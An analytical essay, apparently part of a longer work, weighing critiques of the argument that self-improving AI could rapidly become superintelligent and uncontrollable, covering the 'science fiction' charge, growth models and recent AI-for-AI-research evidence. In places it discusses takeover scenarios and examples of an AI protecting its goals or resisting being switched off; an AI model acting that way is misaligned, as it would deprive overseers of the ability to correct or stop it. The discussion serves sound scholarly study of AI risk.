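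Michael Littman (2015), a professor of computer science at Brown University, called a world in which superintelligent machines enslave or destroy people "purely science fiction." His Live Science essay, *'Rise of the Machines' is Not a Likely Future*, retells Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* as a plot in three acts, ending with "End scene."

Tony Prescott, the director of the Sheffield Centre for Robotics, is milder in the World Economic Forum's *Why artificial intelligence isn't a threat to humankind*. He doubts that "a malevolent AI" would defeat people and sees no need to "hit the panic button just yet", but he doesn't call the idea science fiction.

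In these articles, Sofge was attacking Vinge and Kurzweil, Littman was attacking Bostrom and the Future of Life Institute (a group that had just published an open letter on AI), and Prescott was answering a warning from the physicist Stephen Hawking. None of them was criticizing the institute, but Bostrom's scenario is close to premises 1 to 5, so an objection that refutes his book would also refute most of the institute's case.

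People who call the scenario science fiction may be making any of four charges, which need different answers. They may mean that the idea came from novels, that it borrows its imagery from films, that its advocates tell stories when they should give evidence, or that it functions as a religion.

### Ideas that came from novels

Where an idea came from doesn't settle whether it is true. Littman himself mentions that the word "robot" comes from a 1920 play about a robot doomsday, and factories are now full of robots. The idea also has sources outside science fiction. Good was a mathematician who had broken codes with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, and Vinge credited the singularity to another mathematician, John von Neumann.

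An idea's origin in fiction does matter in one way, because people repeat ideas that make good stories, so the popularity of such an idea is poor evidence for it. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, the artist and scholar Dejan Grba (2025) similarly writes that science fiction can make some concepts seem established, whether or not they are valid, and crowd out alternatives. But he also thinks stories about fantastic technology motivate young readers to build it when they grow up. If so, appearing in a novel makes a machine slightly more likely to be built one day.

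Aaron Saenz, the main writer at the technology site Singularity Hub, argued against the institute's remedy by saying that the hope of making AI friendly was a holdover from Isaac Asimov's robot stories, in which built-in laws stop robots from harming people. He also dismissed the killer machines in *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, because he thought those films were really about the social anxieties of their time. A blog post in The New Atlantis replied that by this standard Asimov's stories are "really" about race relations in the United States. It added that people's worries do shape the robots they build, including military drones.

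Saenz had better arguments than the one about Asimov. He pointed out that military drones already break Asimov's laws, and he doubted that human intelligence could restrain a machine that can modify its own programming. These are serious objections to premise 6 that don't depend on Asimov's fiction.

### Robots that hate people

The Singularity Institute warned about AI that would be indifferent to people. It never predicted that an AI would send robots to hunt them down, as the military computer does in *The Terminator*.

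Amnon Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, concluded that critics often attack the plots of films when they should attack the written hypotheses. Eden had co-edited *Singularity Hypotheses*, a 2013 collection of essays, each with a short rebuttal. He found that nearly all the careful authors rejected the idea of a robot uprising and feared instead that machines would be indifferent to people. He gives the example of the sea mink, which people hunted to extinction without setting out to exterminate it.

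Eden was not a neutral judge, since researchers from the Singularity Institute had spoken at a conference track he helped to organise. He cites only two press articles to support his charge that critics attribute film plots to serious authors. He acknowledges that some advocates encouraged the confusion, since Hawking and other scientists had used films to explain the idea in 2014. Instead of *The Terminator*, he recommends the tale of the Sorcerer's Apprentice, who sets powerful forces to work and can't control them.

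His complaint does fit Littman, who warns against "dread predictions of computers suddenly waking up and turning on us". It also fits Prescott's malevolent AI. But both men have arguments that don't depend on the machine's feelings.

Littman claims that the intelligence explosion "demonstrably violates what we know of computer science and natural intelligence". He says the idea arises from Moore's law, which confuses the institute's argument with Kurzweil's. His stronger point is that somebody has to manufacture faster computers, which takes money and materials. This could slow an intelligence explosion, though it wouldn't stop a machine from improving its software.

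Littman then says that most of the problems people associate with human intelligence are "NP-complete". Computer scientists know of no method for solving such problems exactly that stays fast as the problems get larger, and most believe there isn't one. (His example, finding the factors of a large number, probably isn't NP-complete, although it does seem to be hard.) He says that people manage to solve these problems because "by and large, we cheat", using simplified mental models that give up accuracy for speed.

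That answer undermines his argument. If people get by with approximations, a machine can too, and it only needs better ones to outdo us. The same reply works against his claim that no computer could accurately simulate reality faster than reality itself, since weather forecasters predict tomorrow's rain without tracking every molecule in the air. Littman has good reasons to doubt a very fast intelligence explosion, but "demonstrably violates" is as much an overstatement as Good's "unquestionably".

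Prescott argues that people will always use improved AI to improve themselves, so a hostile machine would have to outwit people together with "whatever loyal AI-tech we are able to command". The argument applies equally to an indifferent machine, so it does challenge premise 4. But Prescott assumes that the AI on the human side is loyal, and the institute feared that nobody would know how to build a loyal one. Prescott's evidence was that the best chess players were teams of humans and computers. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little, if anything.

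### Stories in place of evidence

The charge is most serious when it concerns method. A vivid story can make readers feel they have watched something happen, and they may not notice that nobody gave them a reason to expect it.

Sofge noticed that science fiction writers tend not to explain how the machine becomes intelligent. In Vinge's 1981 novella *True Names*, pages of battle come before a few paragraphs on the origin of the villain, a government security program that someone failed to delete completely and that "slowly grew". In *The Terminator*, the computer simply "got smart". Sofge thought that believers in the singularity left out the same explanation, trusting that enough processing power would produce intelligence.

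Vinge's novella skips over how the machine comes to exist. The institute at least openly admitted this gap in its 2010 statement, but a reader who accepted its account of what would follow still had to take the machine's arrival on trust.

Yudkowsky saw the danger of arguing from stories early. LessWrong's *Generalization from fictional evidence* traces the phrase to a talk he gave in 2003. He developed the idea in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), where he complains that when he brings up advanced AI, more than half the time people first mention *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots.

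Yudkowsky thinks people treat *The Terminator* as a historical case, as if its nuclear war had happened on some other planet, and ask whether it will happen here too. He doesn't think they literally believe such films, since nobody who had seen *The Terminator* hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the war in the story.

Yudkowsky's deeper objection is that an author can't write "I don't know". He illustrates this with a story in which the hero enters an alien spaceship with a weapon that is a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45%. The result is unreadable, so authors choose one weapon and one line of events, while a forecaster has to keep all the possibilities and their probabilities.

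He also explains why it is a mistake to start a discussion from a film plot. Each "bit" of evidence halves the number of possibilities still open. If a scenario is detailed enough to be one of 2^100 possibilities (about 10^30), it takes 98 bits to narrow them down to four, and a few more can make the right answer nearly certain. Almost all the evidence is needed to get down to those four, and a person who begins by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has skipped that step.

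Winfield made much the same complaint in 2014 about people who worried about superintelligence. It is one of the better objections to the case made by the institute's founder, who had published the principle behind it seven years earlier.

Yudkowsky's rule also helps the institute's case, because it implies that a film about killer machines is not evidence for or against the claim that machines will kill people. A critic who rejects the scenario because it reminds him of *The Terminator* is arguing from fiction as much as a believer who accepts it for that reason.

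The institute kept to the rule in some of its examples but not in others. Yudkowsky admits in the essay that he once broke it. During a discussion of whether brain-computer links would make people much more intelligent, someone mentioned a character in a Vinge novel who had such a link and didn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was defending the abilities of a fictional character.

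The paperclip maximiser illustrates what an indifferent machine would be like. Nobody at the institute expected an AI to maximise paperclips, and the argument about scarce resources is just as strong without the example.

Gandhi and his pill carry more of the argument. The reader accepts the example because he knows what sort of man Gandhi was. It shows that the idea of an AI protecting its goals is coherent, but it can't show that real machines have goals of the kind a person has. (Omohundro's chess-playing robot, which resists being switched off, has the same limitation.)

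The institute comes closest to breaking the rule with its nanotechnology example. Yudkowsky objects that *The Matrix* makes people think of robot armies and a long struggle, "not a superintelligence snapping nanotechnological fingers". He gives no evidence for the second picture in the essay, and the nanotechnology in his 2006 chapter is also a supposition.

He could reply that nanotechnology only stands in for whatever a superior intelligence might invent. That would be reasonable, but then readers should give the molecular machinery no weight. Some readers did give it weight, as Kruel's question about it shows. The institute still used storytelling later, as in the invented account of an AI takeover in MIRI's 2025 book.

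On the whole, the institute's written case is less like a story than the critics say. It includes no prediction of what the AI will want or when it will arrive, and a vague claim needs less evidence than a detailed one. The 2010 statement uses "might" where a novelist would have to choose one outcome. But Yudkowsky himself held that a forecast should be a spread of probabilities, and the institute didn't give Kruel any probabilities when he asked for them.

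### The comparison with religion

Several scholars have compared the singularity to religion. Geraci and Robinson summarise Geraci's work on "Apocalyptic AI", in which he argues that the popular science of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec takes its structure from Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. The theologian Cole-Turner (2012) compares the singularity with the future that popular Christian writers expect.

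Kurzweil is an easy target for this comparison because he offers a date, a transformed world and an escape from death. The institute also described an end of the world, with Friendly AI as a saviour of sorts. But it did not promise that anyone would build Friendly AI, and in its scenario the donors would die with everyone else if nobody did.

Eden reported that people used the word "singularity" for two very different scenarios, which helps to explain why critics treated them alike. In one, machines become superintelligent and may threaten humanity. In the other, which authors usually present as a utopia, people merge with technology and overcome ageing and disease. The religious comparison fits the second much better.

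*Heavenly Computation* (Proudfoot, 2016) reviews Eric Steinhart's *Digital Afterlives*, a book that gives philosophical support to the claims of technological futurists. Diane Proudfoot describes the genre, in which she includes Bostrom and Kurzweil, as a mixture of computer science and philosophy with "sometimes more than a touch of science fiction". Doubts about a digital afterlife may well be justified, but her criticism has limited force against the institute's case because its six premises don't include the claim that anybody will have one.

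Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011) argue in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* that people who believe in the singularity are fideists, meaning that they believe on faith, without support from reason or observation. They looked for both kinds of support and found neither, so their accusation doesn't depend on whether the scenario resembles science fiction. They add that Descartes, Pascal and Leibniz thought poorly of fideism even in religion, and they doubt that anyone should take it seriously in science.

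Calling the singularity a religious belief is another way of complaining that its premises lack support. The complaint doesn't show whether the singularity will happen, since people can believe a true thing for bad reasons. It is also too sweeping, because Good offered an argument, even if it has gaps, and so wasn't relying on faith alone.

The accusation of religious belief also assumes that its targets are sure a superintelligence is coming. Someone could give the institute's scenario a 10% chance and still want a few people to work on it, just as people insure their houses against fires they don't expect. The institute had supporters of both kinds. The commenters who provoked Goertzel sounded sure, while the 2010 statement was much more cautious.

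A religious tone is still a reason for outsiders to check the arguments more thoroughly, because people who think they are among the few who can save the world have strong motives to go on thinking so. But the tone doesn't show that the danger is imaginary, since campaigners against nuclear weapons have also warned that the world may end unless people change their ways.

### The charge after language models

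Grba's paper, which he presented in 2025 and put online in February 2026, combines nearly all these complaints. He aims it mainly at Bostrom and the academic study of existential risk, and hardly at all at MIRI. He cites one critic who suggests that readers can usually replace "superintelligence" with "magic", "miracle" or "deity" without changing the meaning of such stories.

Replacing "AI" with "deity" is a useful test, and the results for the institute's texts are mixed. When Yudkowsky's AI rearranges the solar system unopposed, "deity" would work just as well. The substitution fails for the argument about resources, because that argument depends on a machine that needs energy and has to take it from somewhere.

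Grba knows that the serious worry is about indifference. He describes how a powerful optimising program could cause collateral damage, and he grants that engineers might irreversibly hand critical tasks to systems they can't adequately control. He is less careful with Bostrom. He says Bostrom assumes that any intelligent agent will tend to dominate because natural selection made people and animals that way, and he objects that software with a fixed goal would not adopt domination as its "ultimate purpose". Bostrom's argument doesn't require it to, because he holds, as the institute does, that an AI would seek power because power is useful for almost any other purpose.

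Much of the paper is about the people who hold these views and the interests they serve. Grba cites a racist email that Bostrom wrote in 1996 and the fraud conviction of Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent effective altruism donor. He also argues that leading AI companies talk about existential danger so that regulation will favor them. That is a good reason to be suspicious when a company asks for rules that would exclude its rivals. But it applies poorly to a small institute with no product to sell, and it has no bearing on whether the premises are true.

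The charge has also changed over time. Sofge suggested that maybe no one in power cared about the singularity because they recognised it as science fiction, whereas Grba complains that people in power listen to such ideas too much and that existential risk thinkers advise companies and governments. Official attention deserves little weight either way, but if indifference counted against the idea in 2014, interest should count slightly in its favour now.

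Grba's strongest argument is that nobody has a precise definition of intelligence and that the arrival of superintelligence would be a unique event, so forecasters have no earlier cases against which to check their predictions. He concludes that such speculation is "utterly frivolous" and has no legitimate place in policymaking.

Nobody has seen the AI scenario happen, which should make everyone distrust exact probabilities, but the danger can still deserve attention. Grba lists nuclear weapons among the urgent dangers, though nobody has seen a full-scale nuclear war either. People who study that danger break it into parts they can observe, such as false alarms and the effects of smaller explosions. Researchers can study AI the same way by testing how fast systems improve, what they do to reach a goal, and whether they resist correction.

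## Would a machine that improves itself become superintelligent quickly?

Premise 2 is the claim that an AI able to improve itself will do so fast. The institute seldom put a number on "fast". *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) quotes one from Yudkowsky's chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, in the premise that self-improvement, once past a critical point, "reaches superintelligence on a timescale of weeks or less". Bostrom later defined a fast takeoff as one lasting minutes, hours or days. The 2010 statement claimed only that superintelligence might arrive before anyone had adequate safety measures. That could mean years, so an argument against a takeoff within hours may not refute it.

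### A quantity without a unit

A forecast that intelligence will grow a hundredfold needs a unit of intelligence, and the institute never supplied one. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists measurement among the objections to the singularity. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) calls this objection a "quibble", but it is a good one, because exponential growth in intelligence is linear on a logarithmic scale.

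Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses chess to show that whether progress looks linear or exponential depends on how it is measured. Chess programs have gained Elo points (the standard chess rating) at a roughly steady rate, so their progress looks linear in points. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. A gain of 400 points multiplies those odds by ten, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by odds.

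Premise 2 can be defended without a unit of intelligence if it is stated in terms of time. The danger depends on how long it takes to get from a machine that does AI research as well as its makers do to one they can't control, and that can be measured in months. But defenders can't describe a machine as a thousand times more intelligent than people and treat that number as evidence of what it could do.

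In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. His measure averages an agent's expected performance over all the environments it might face, with more weight on the simpler ones, and gives a number between zero and one. An ideal agent called AIXI gets the top score. Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer could carry out its calculations, but real agents can come closer and closer to it.

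Hutter didn't think a scale with a maximum settled whether intelligence could explode. He imagined a chess program whose skill, I, rises steadily to 1, which represents perfect play, and then stops. There is no explosion on that scale, but if skill is measured as 1/(1 − I), the program scores 10 when I is 0.9, 1,000 when I is 0.999, and infinity at perfect play. Hutter found the original scale more natural for chess. But he also pointed out that a tiny lead near the maximum might decide who survives, much as a split second decides a race. A limit on intelligence therefore doesn't protect anyone who is some way below it, and Hutter doubted that people are close to it.

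### Faster thinking and better thinking

In 1996, before he founded the institute, Yudkowsky gave a short argument for an explosion, which Hutter quotes. Computing speeds double every two years. If AIs with human ability took over the research behind this, their speed would double after two years, so the next doubling would take one year, the one after that six months, and the next three months. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on adds up to 4, their speed would become infinite after four years.

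Hutter thought this the most compelling argument for a singularity, but it is an argument about speed. If somebody runs a simulated mind and its simulated surroundings a thousand times faster, the mind doesn't notice any difference. If two programs always give the same answers and one gives them sooner, it isn't obvious that the quicker one is more intelligent. People are more intelligent than dogs without being faster. (Greg Fish, another of the institute's critics, also remarked that faster is not smarter.)

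Hutter accepted that if an agent speeds up and the rest of the world doesn't, the agent has longer to think about each decision and should decide better. But he suspected that this advantage has a limit, because anyone can work out only so much from a small amount of information.

The distinction matters more for deciding what to call the explosion than for deciding whether to worry about it. A company whose researchers did a year's thinking in a day would soon be far ahead of its rivals, even if the researchers were no cleverer than before. But it would spend most of its time waiting for experiments to finish, which is one of the better objections to premise 2.

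### Walsh's six arguments

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, accepted much of premise 1, since he expected machines with superhuman intelligence within 30 or 40 years. He gave six reasons to doubt that exponential self-improvement would produce them. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, had published nearly the same objections a year earlier but drawn a different conclusion. *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017) addresses Walsh's reasons in turn.

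Walsh wrote that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Yampolskiy replied that nobody has done the experiment. Animals have learned some sign language and basic arithmetic, and he thought that a dog with thousands of years of training might play a decent game. This is a strange argument to rely on, but Walsh's comparison is also poor. Premise 2 is about a machine that can already do AI research, and such a machine would do more research if it ran faster.

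Walsh then asked why human intelligence should be the tipping point. Copernicus and Darwin both taught people that they are less special than they thought, and Walsh saw no reason why growth should take off just as machines pass us. Yampolskiy appealed to the Church–Turing thesis, on which a person with unlimited time and paper can compute whatever any computer can. But an ordinary laptop with unlimited memory has the same power, so the thesis doesn't show that human intelligence is a threshold. A simpler answer is that human-level skill matters here only because people now do most of the work of improving AI, so something changes when a machine can do that work as well as they can. Walsh was right, though, that such a machine might still be unable to do the work well enough to start an explosion.

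His next argument, which he considered one of the strongest, was that being good at a task is different from being good at improving at it. Deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition, but a program that recognises speech doesn't improve deep learning, and people had made every advance in the method. People aren't good at improving their own intelligence either. IQ scores have risen over the past century, but slowly. Yampolskiy answered that a superintelligence would by definition be better than people at everything, including AI research. That's true, but premise 2 is supposed to explain how a machine becomes superintelligent, so he can't assume that it already is. Yampolskiy seems to have recognised the difficulty, because he called this "probably the strongest of all presented objections".

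The gap Walsh described disappears if the task is AI research. Machines that could do AI research were a remote prospect in 2016, and whether they still are is an empirical question.

Walsh's fourth argument was diminishing returns. AI research often starts with easy gains and then gets stuck. If the first round of improvement adds half of a system's original intelligence and each later round adds half as much as the one before, the system can improve for ever without doubling its original intelligence. Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, had similarly argued that the deeper researchers go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need. He called this the "complexity brake".

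Yampolskiy replied that returns can diminish for ever without imposing a ceiling. For example, the terms of the series 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … keep shrinking, yet their sum grows without limit. This is correct, but it's a weak defence of a *fast* explosion, because it takes 12,367 terms for the sum to pass 10.

The fifth argument concerned physical limits. No machine can send signals faster than light, and Walsh suggested that intelligence might also have undiscovered limits, just as there seems to be a limit of 100 to 250 on the number of stable relationships a person can maintain. Yampolskiy said that such limits may lie too far above human intelligence to matter. He added that physical constants might be changing, but this does not help his case. Neither of them knew where the limits are.

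Walsh's last argument was about computational complexity, which Littman had also raised, and he added that no computer can solve some problems. Yampolskiy replied that a machine can be superintelligent without solving impossible problems, since there are plenty of solvable ones at every level of difficulty. He was right, and the answer to Littman's complexity argument also applies to Walsh's, since the machine only needs to find better approximations than we do.

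Of the six, diminishing returns and the difference between doing a task and improving at it bear most directly on premise 2. Both are about how much a system's ability to improve itself increases when the system gets better.

### The mathematics of returns

Let I stand for the system's capability, on whatever scale one has chosen. A simple model sets the speed of improvement at

dI/dt = cI^k

where c is a constant and k measures how strongly capability feeds back into further improvement. If capability doubles, the speed of improvement goes up by a factor of 2^k.

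When k is below 1, the system keeps improving, but its percentage growth rate falls. When k is exactly 1, that rate stays constant and growth is exponential. When k is above 1, the rate keeps rising, and the equation gives infinite capability at a finite time, which is 1/(c(k − 1)) for a starting level of 1.

Suppose that three systems all start at 1 and all improve at an initial rate of 10% a year.

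| Years | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 50 | 12.25 | 148 | infinite since year 10 |

The three growth curves are almost impossible to tell apart after one year. After nine years one is well ahead, and at ten years its equation has no finite value. Early data could therefore support any of the three.

AI developers work in rounds, so growth can also be calculated round by round. If each round makes a system 10% more capable, fifty rounds multiply its capability by about 117. If the first round brings 10% but each later gain is half the size of the last (5%, 2.5%, 1.25%), the total never passes about 1.21 times the starting level, however many rounds there are. Yampolskiy's kind of series falls in between. With gains of 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on, the system is about 1.56 times as capable after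 fifty rounds, and it needs some 6 billion rounds to become ten times as capable. So two people can agree that a machine will improve itself by 10% in the first round and still disagree about whether the result is a superintelligence or a slightly better program.

Intelligence has no unit, so nobody can say what k is for it until somebody fixes a scale. If capability grows exponentially on one scale, k is 1, but on a logarithmic version of that scale the growth is linear and k is 0. Ord shows that if a quantity reaches infinity by some date, so does its logarithm, which means that result holds on both scales.

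Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, is not sure that anyone in the field expects real infinities. The equation would stop fitting before the critical date. He also thinks k above 1 is less likely than the equation suggests, because a real system improves in rounds that each take some time. If every round takes at least a minute, there are only finitely many rounds before any given date, and finitely many finite gains can't add up to infinity. Growth can still be faster than exponential, but it can't have a vertical asymptote unless the rounds keep getting shorter with no lower limit, as they do in Yudkowsky's 1996 argument.

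Ord thinks it very unlikely that rounds of self-improvement could keep getting shorter without limit in practice. Some ways of improving AI take seconds, such as rewriting the instructions and tools around a model. Designing a better way to train a model takes months, and replacing the machines that make advanced chips takes decades. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up while AI shortened the rounds, continue exponentially at a faster rate once they could get no shorter, and then level off.

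Premise 2 doesn't require infinite growth, so exponential growth could still support it. If each round improves the machine by 10%, fifty rounds would take fifty years at one round a year, but less than a year at one round a week. Growth is exponential in both cases, but only the faster one would catch people unprepared.

### Thorstad on the growth assumptions

The most thorough case against premise 2 is *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), by David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence and that general intelligence is a sensible idea. He disputes the assumption that intelligence will grow fast and keep growing fast through several orders of magnitude.

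He points out that rapid growth often ends. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known 1960 paper projected that the trend would lead to an infinite population by 2026. It is now 2026, and the population is about 8 billion.

Growth slows partly because good ideas get harder to find. Pharmaceutical companies got more than forty approved drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Thorstad's main example from computing is Moore's law. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of chip research fell by a factor of eighteen, and the industry kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip only by using far more labour and money. He argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty because it lies in the problems themselves, whoever works on them.

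His figure, an eighteen-fold rise in effort over about 21 doublings, means that each doubling took roughly 14% more effort than the last. In Yudkowsky's argument, AI researchers who run on the new chips work twice as fast after each doubling. If the job required only thinking, the doublings would take 2 years, then 1.14, then 0.65, and so on, for a total of about 4.7 years instead of 4. Ideas that get harder to find at that rate would barely delay the explosion. Growth would slow to a steady exponential only if each doubling took twice the effort of the one before.

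Thorstad's argument is stronger for chip-making, which requires much more than thinking. Somebody has to mine the materials, build the factories and generate the power. If even one step takes a tenth of the total time and can't be sped up, the whole process can never go more than ten times as fast.

Luuk, who works in research at the drug company Pfizer, applies this to experiments. In his model, a more intelligent agent is better at choosing which hypothesis to test but has to wait just as long for the result. An agent that picks the best available hypothesis 90% of the time can never be more than nine times as fast as one that does so 10% of the time. In his simulations, even an agent that always picked the best hypothesis needed about 95 times as long in a "physical" setting, where each test took 100 units of time, as in a "digital" one, where it took 1. The limit of nine comes from how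 he set up the model, which doesn't allow for an agent that invents a quicker test or learns more from each one. But he is right that waiting for results limits how much intelligence can speed up research, and he accepts that this argument is weakest for purely digital work. AI research is mostly digital, although a large training run can still take months.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey that found exponential increases in computing power but only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks. The chess result depends on the scale, since a linear gain in Elo points is an exponential gain in the odds of winning. Critics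 of an intelligence explosion therefore need to specify a unit of intelligence, as its advocates do.

Thorstad's criticism of the arguments *for* fast growth is harder to answer. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed in 2010 that a designer's skill at designing intelligent machines rises in proportion to its intelligence. If every round takes the same time, that amounts to k = 1. Chalmers's evidence was that Alan Turing, who was not very different from an average person, designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of the field, when easy discoveries remained, so it can't show that the proportion would hold over many rounds. Besides, many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and much worse at designing computers.

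Bostrom models the rate of improvement in AI as the design effort going into it divided by the difficulty of improving it. In one version of the model, capability doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad shows that Bostrom's reasons for expecting the difficulty to stay low mostly describe improvements that might come quickly at first. For instance, the first computer copy of a human brain might plausibly soon run faster once programmers found parts they could simplify, but that is no reason to expect a thousandfold gain.

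Thorstad demands "extraordinary evidence" because he is attacking an extraordinary claim, that machines will come to exceed people as far as people exceed mice. He shows that nobody had good grounds for predicting this with confidence. The institute's more cautious authors claimed less. People might be unable to control a machine ten times as productive as the best research team, and none of Thorstad's five reasons shows that growth would stop before that point. In 2010 Goertzel held that a hard takeoff was possible and that he had no idea how to estimate the odds, which was closer to what the arguments on both sides could support.

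### One machine or a whole economy

In the best-known debate on the subject, in 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued as much about who would make the gains as about how fast they would come.

Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, whose tools are useful for improving one another. It plans to keep improving them in private until it can emerge and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. His real example was Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team had shown the public the mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext. Few groups have ever had such a lead in such a useful technology. Yet its tools never made the team especially productive, even at making tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke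 up.

Hanson's explanation was that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones "usually accumulate from a large community of tool builders and users". He saw no reason why a single AI or a small team of AIs would be an exception. He also thought that discoveries leak to competitors. Farming and industry left a smaller gap between winners and losers than earlier revolutions had, mainly because rivals could copy what worked.

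Yudkowsky thought that farming set "too low a standard" and that the right comparison was the arrival of human brains, which did take over the world. He believed Engelbart lacked a strong enough feedback loop. The mouse made Engelbart's colleagues a little more efficient but no cleverer, while an AI that improves its own design changes the thing that does the designing. Yudkowsky called this factor "recursivity". Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood it and didn't see why AIs would build on their own successes any more than human teams with tools do.

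Hutter reports Hanson's estimates that the world economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Hanson thought intelligent machines might shorten this doubling time to a month or even a week. But he expected the whole economy to speed up together, rather than one machine to leave everyone else behind.

The years since have gone more as Hanson described. Several companies build models of similar ability and copy one another's methods, and many people contribute small improvements. Most of the work is trial and error. By one estimate, only 10% of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments. But Yudkowsky was describing what would happen after machines took over the research, so what has happened so far can't show that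 he was wrong.

Faster growth in capability would turn the same small lead into a much bigger advantage. Suppose a rival is three months behind. The leader is 1.33 times as capable as the rival if capability grows by 10% a month, and 8 times as capable if it doubles every month. This effect is one of Ord's reasons for thinking that self-improving AI might be extremely dangerous.

### What AI now does for AI research

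Walsh and Thorstad disagreed with Yudkowsky and Bostrom about how much each improvement to a machine would help it make the next one, but neither side had measured this. For most of the debate they couldn't have, because no AI system did enough research for them to measure its effect.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, have now made a rough attempt. The lead author works at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and most of the others are academic economists. They ask whether AI progress would speed up by itself if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stayed fixed, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. It depends on a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to the research effort, and more research produces better algorithms. Progress accelerates by itself only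 if the strengths of the links in this loop multiply to more than 1.

They estimate the return to research at about 1, because algorithms have become roughly three times as efficient each year while the resources going into research have also roughly tripled. They put the response of capability to better algorithms at about 6.5, on a scale derived from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. For the product to exceed 1, the remaining factor, the effect of capability on research productivity, has to be at least 1/6.5, which means each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by about 15%.

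Cunningham and colleagues had almost no direct evidence of how much higher-scoring models speed up engineers, so they estimated it from what engineers reported. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and the company's staff have since reported a fourfold gain, which works out to about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, though it appears to be getting stronger.

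They acknowledge that a good deal could be wrong with this estimate, and they think the fourfold gain is very likely too high. A twofold gain would give about 4% a point instead of 9%. The 6.5 figure also assumes that better algorithms help as much as more computing power does, but there is evidence that many of them give their full benefit only in very large training runs, which would weaken the loop when computing power is fixed. However, the 9% may understate the current feedback, because it is an average over a period when the feedback was probably rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing that went to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, the engineers' gain would have had to be about ninefold instead of fourfold, which is much larger but not absurdly so.

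In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. This figure needs an outside check because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and, as a company that sells AI, has an interest in the result. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the developer's report on its tests of the model), Anthropic found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI.

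Thorstad's bottlenecks make these two findings more compatible than they seem. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the pace this way would require AI to do 50% of the work, and a tenfold gain would require 90%. (AI also helps with work that people lead, so the actual calculation is more complicated.) A share that rises steadily would therefore have little effect for a long time and then a large one. Treating today's modest gain as proof that there will be no explosion is the same mistake people made when they projected an infinite population for 2026.

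The evidence does not yet support premise 2 in its strong form. AI has begun to improve itself, though people still do much of the work, and superintelligence has not followed within weeks. But this does not refute Yudkowsky's forecast, because his deadline ran from a critical point that AI may not have reached.

Some of the critics' claims have proved wrong. Walsh's statement that deep learning had not improved itself was already slightly out of date in 2016, when researchers used neural networks to find better methods of training neural networks. Ord lists later examples, including an AI-designed method for multiplying matrices, the basic operation in such networks. These contributions are small, but Walsh had said that this kind of feedback was missing.

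Rodney Brooks, one of the sceptics who spoke at the Singularity Summit, wrote that no program understood a one-page program as well as a beginning student does. This was a good objection, because a system that can't follow a page of code can hardly rewrite itself, but it no longer holds. Current language models can explain a page of code, find the mistakes in it and rewrite it, which is about what we expect of a beginner. They have also been used on much longer programs. In July 2026 Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, reported on porting it with AI. Porting software means adapting it to a new language or system while keeping what it does, which requires working out what the existing code is for.

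Sumner's report is a developer's account of his own project, not a controlled test. For premise 2, it's enough that a language model's changes to code work, even if the model doesn't really understand the code. The changes often don't yet work at the level of an expert. Cunningham and colleagues note that recent models beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to solve optimisation problems, but still fail most of the time at complex debugging.

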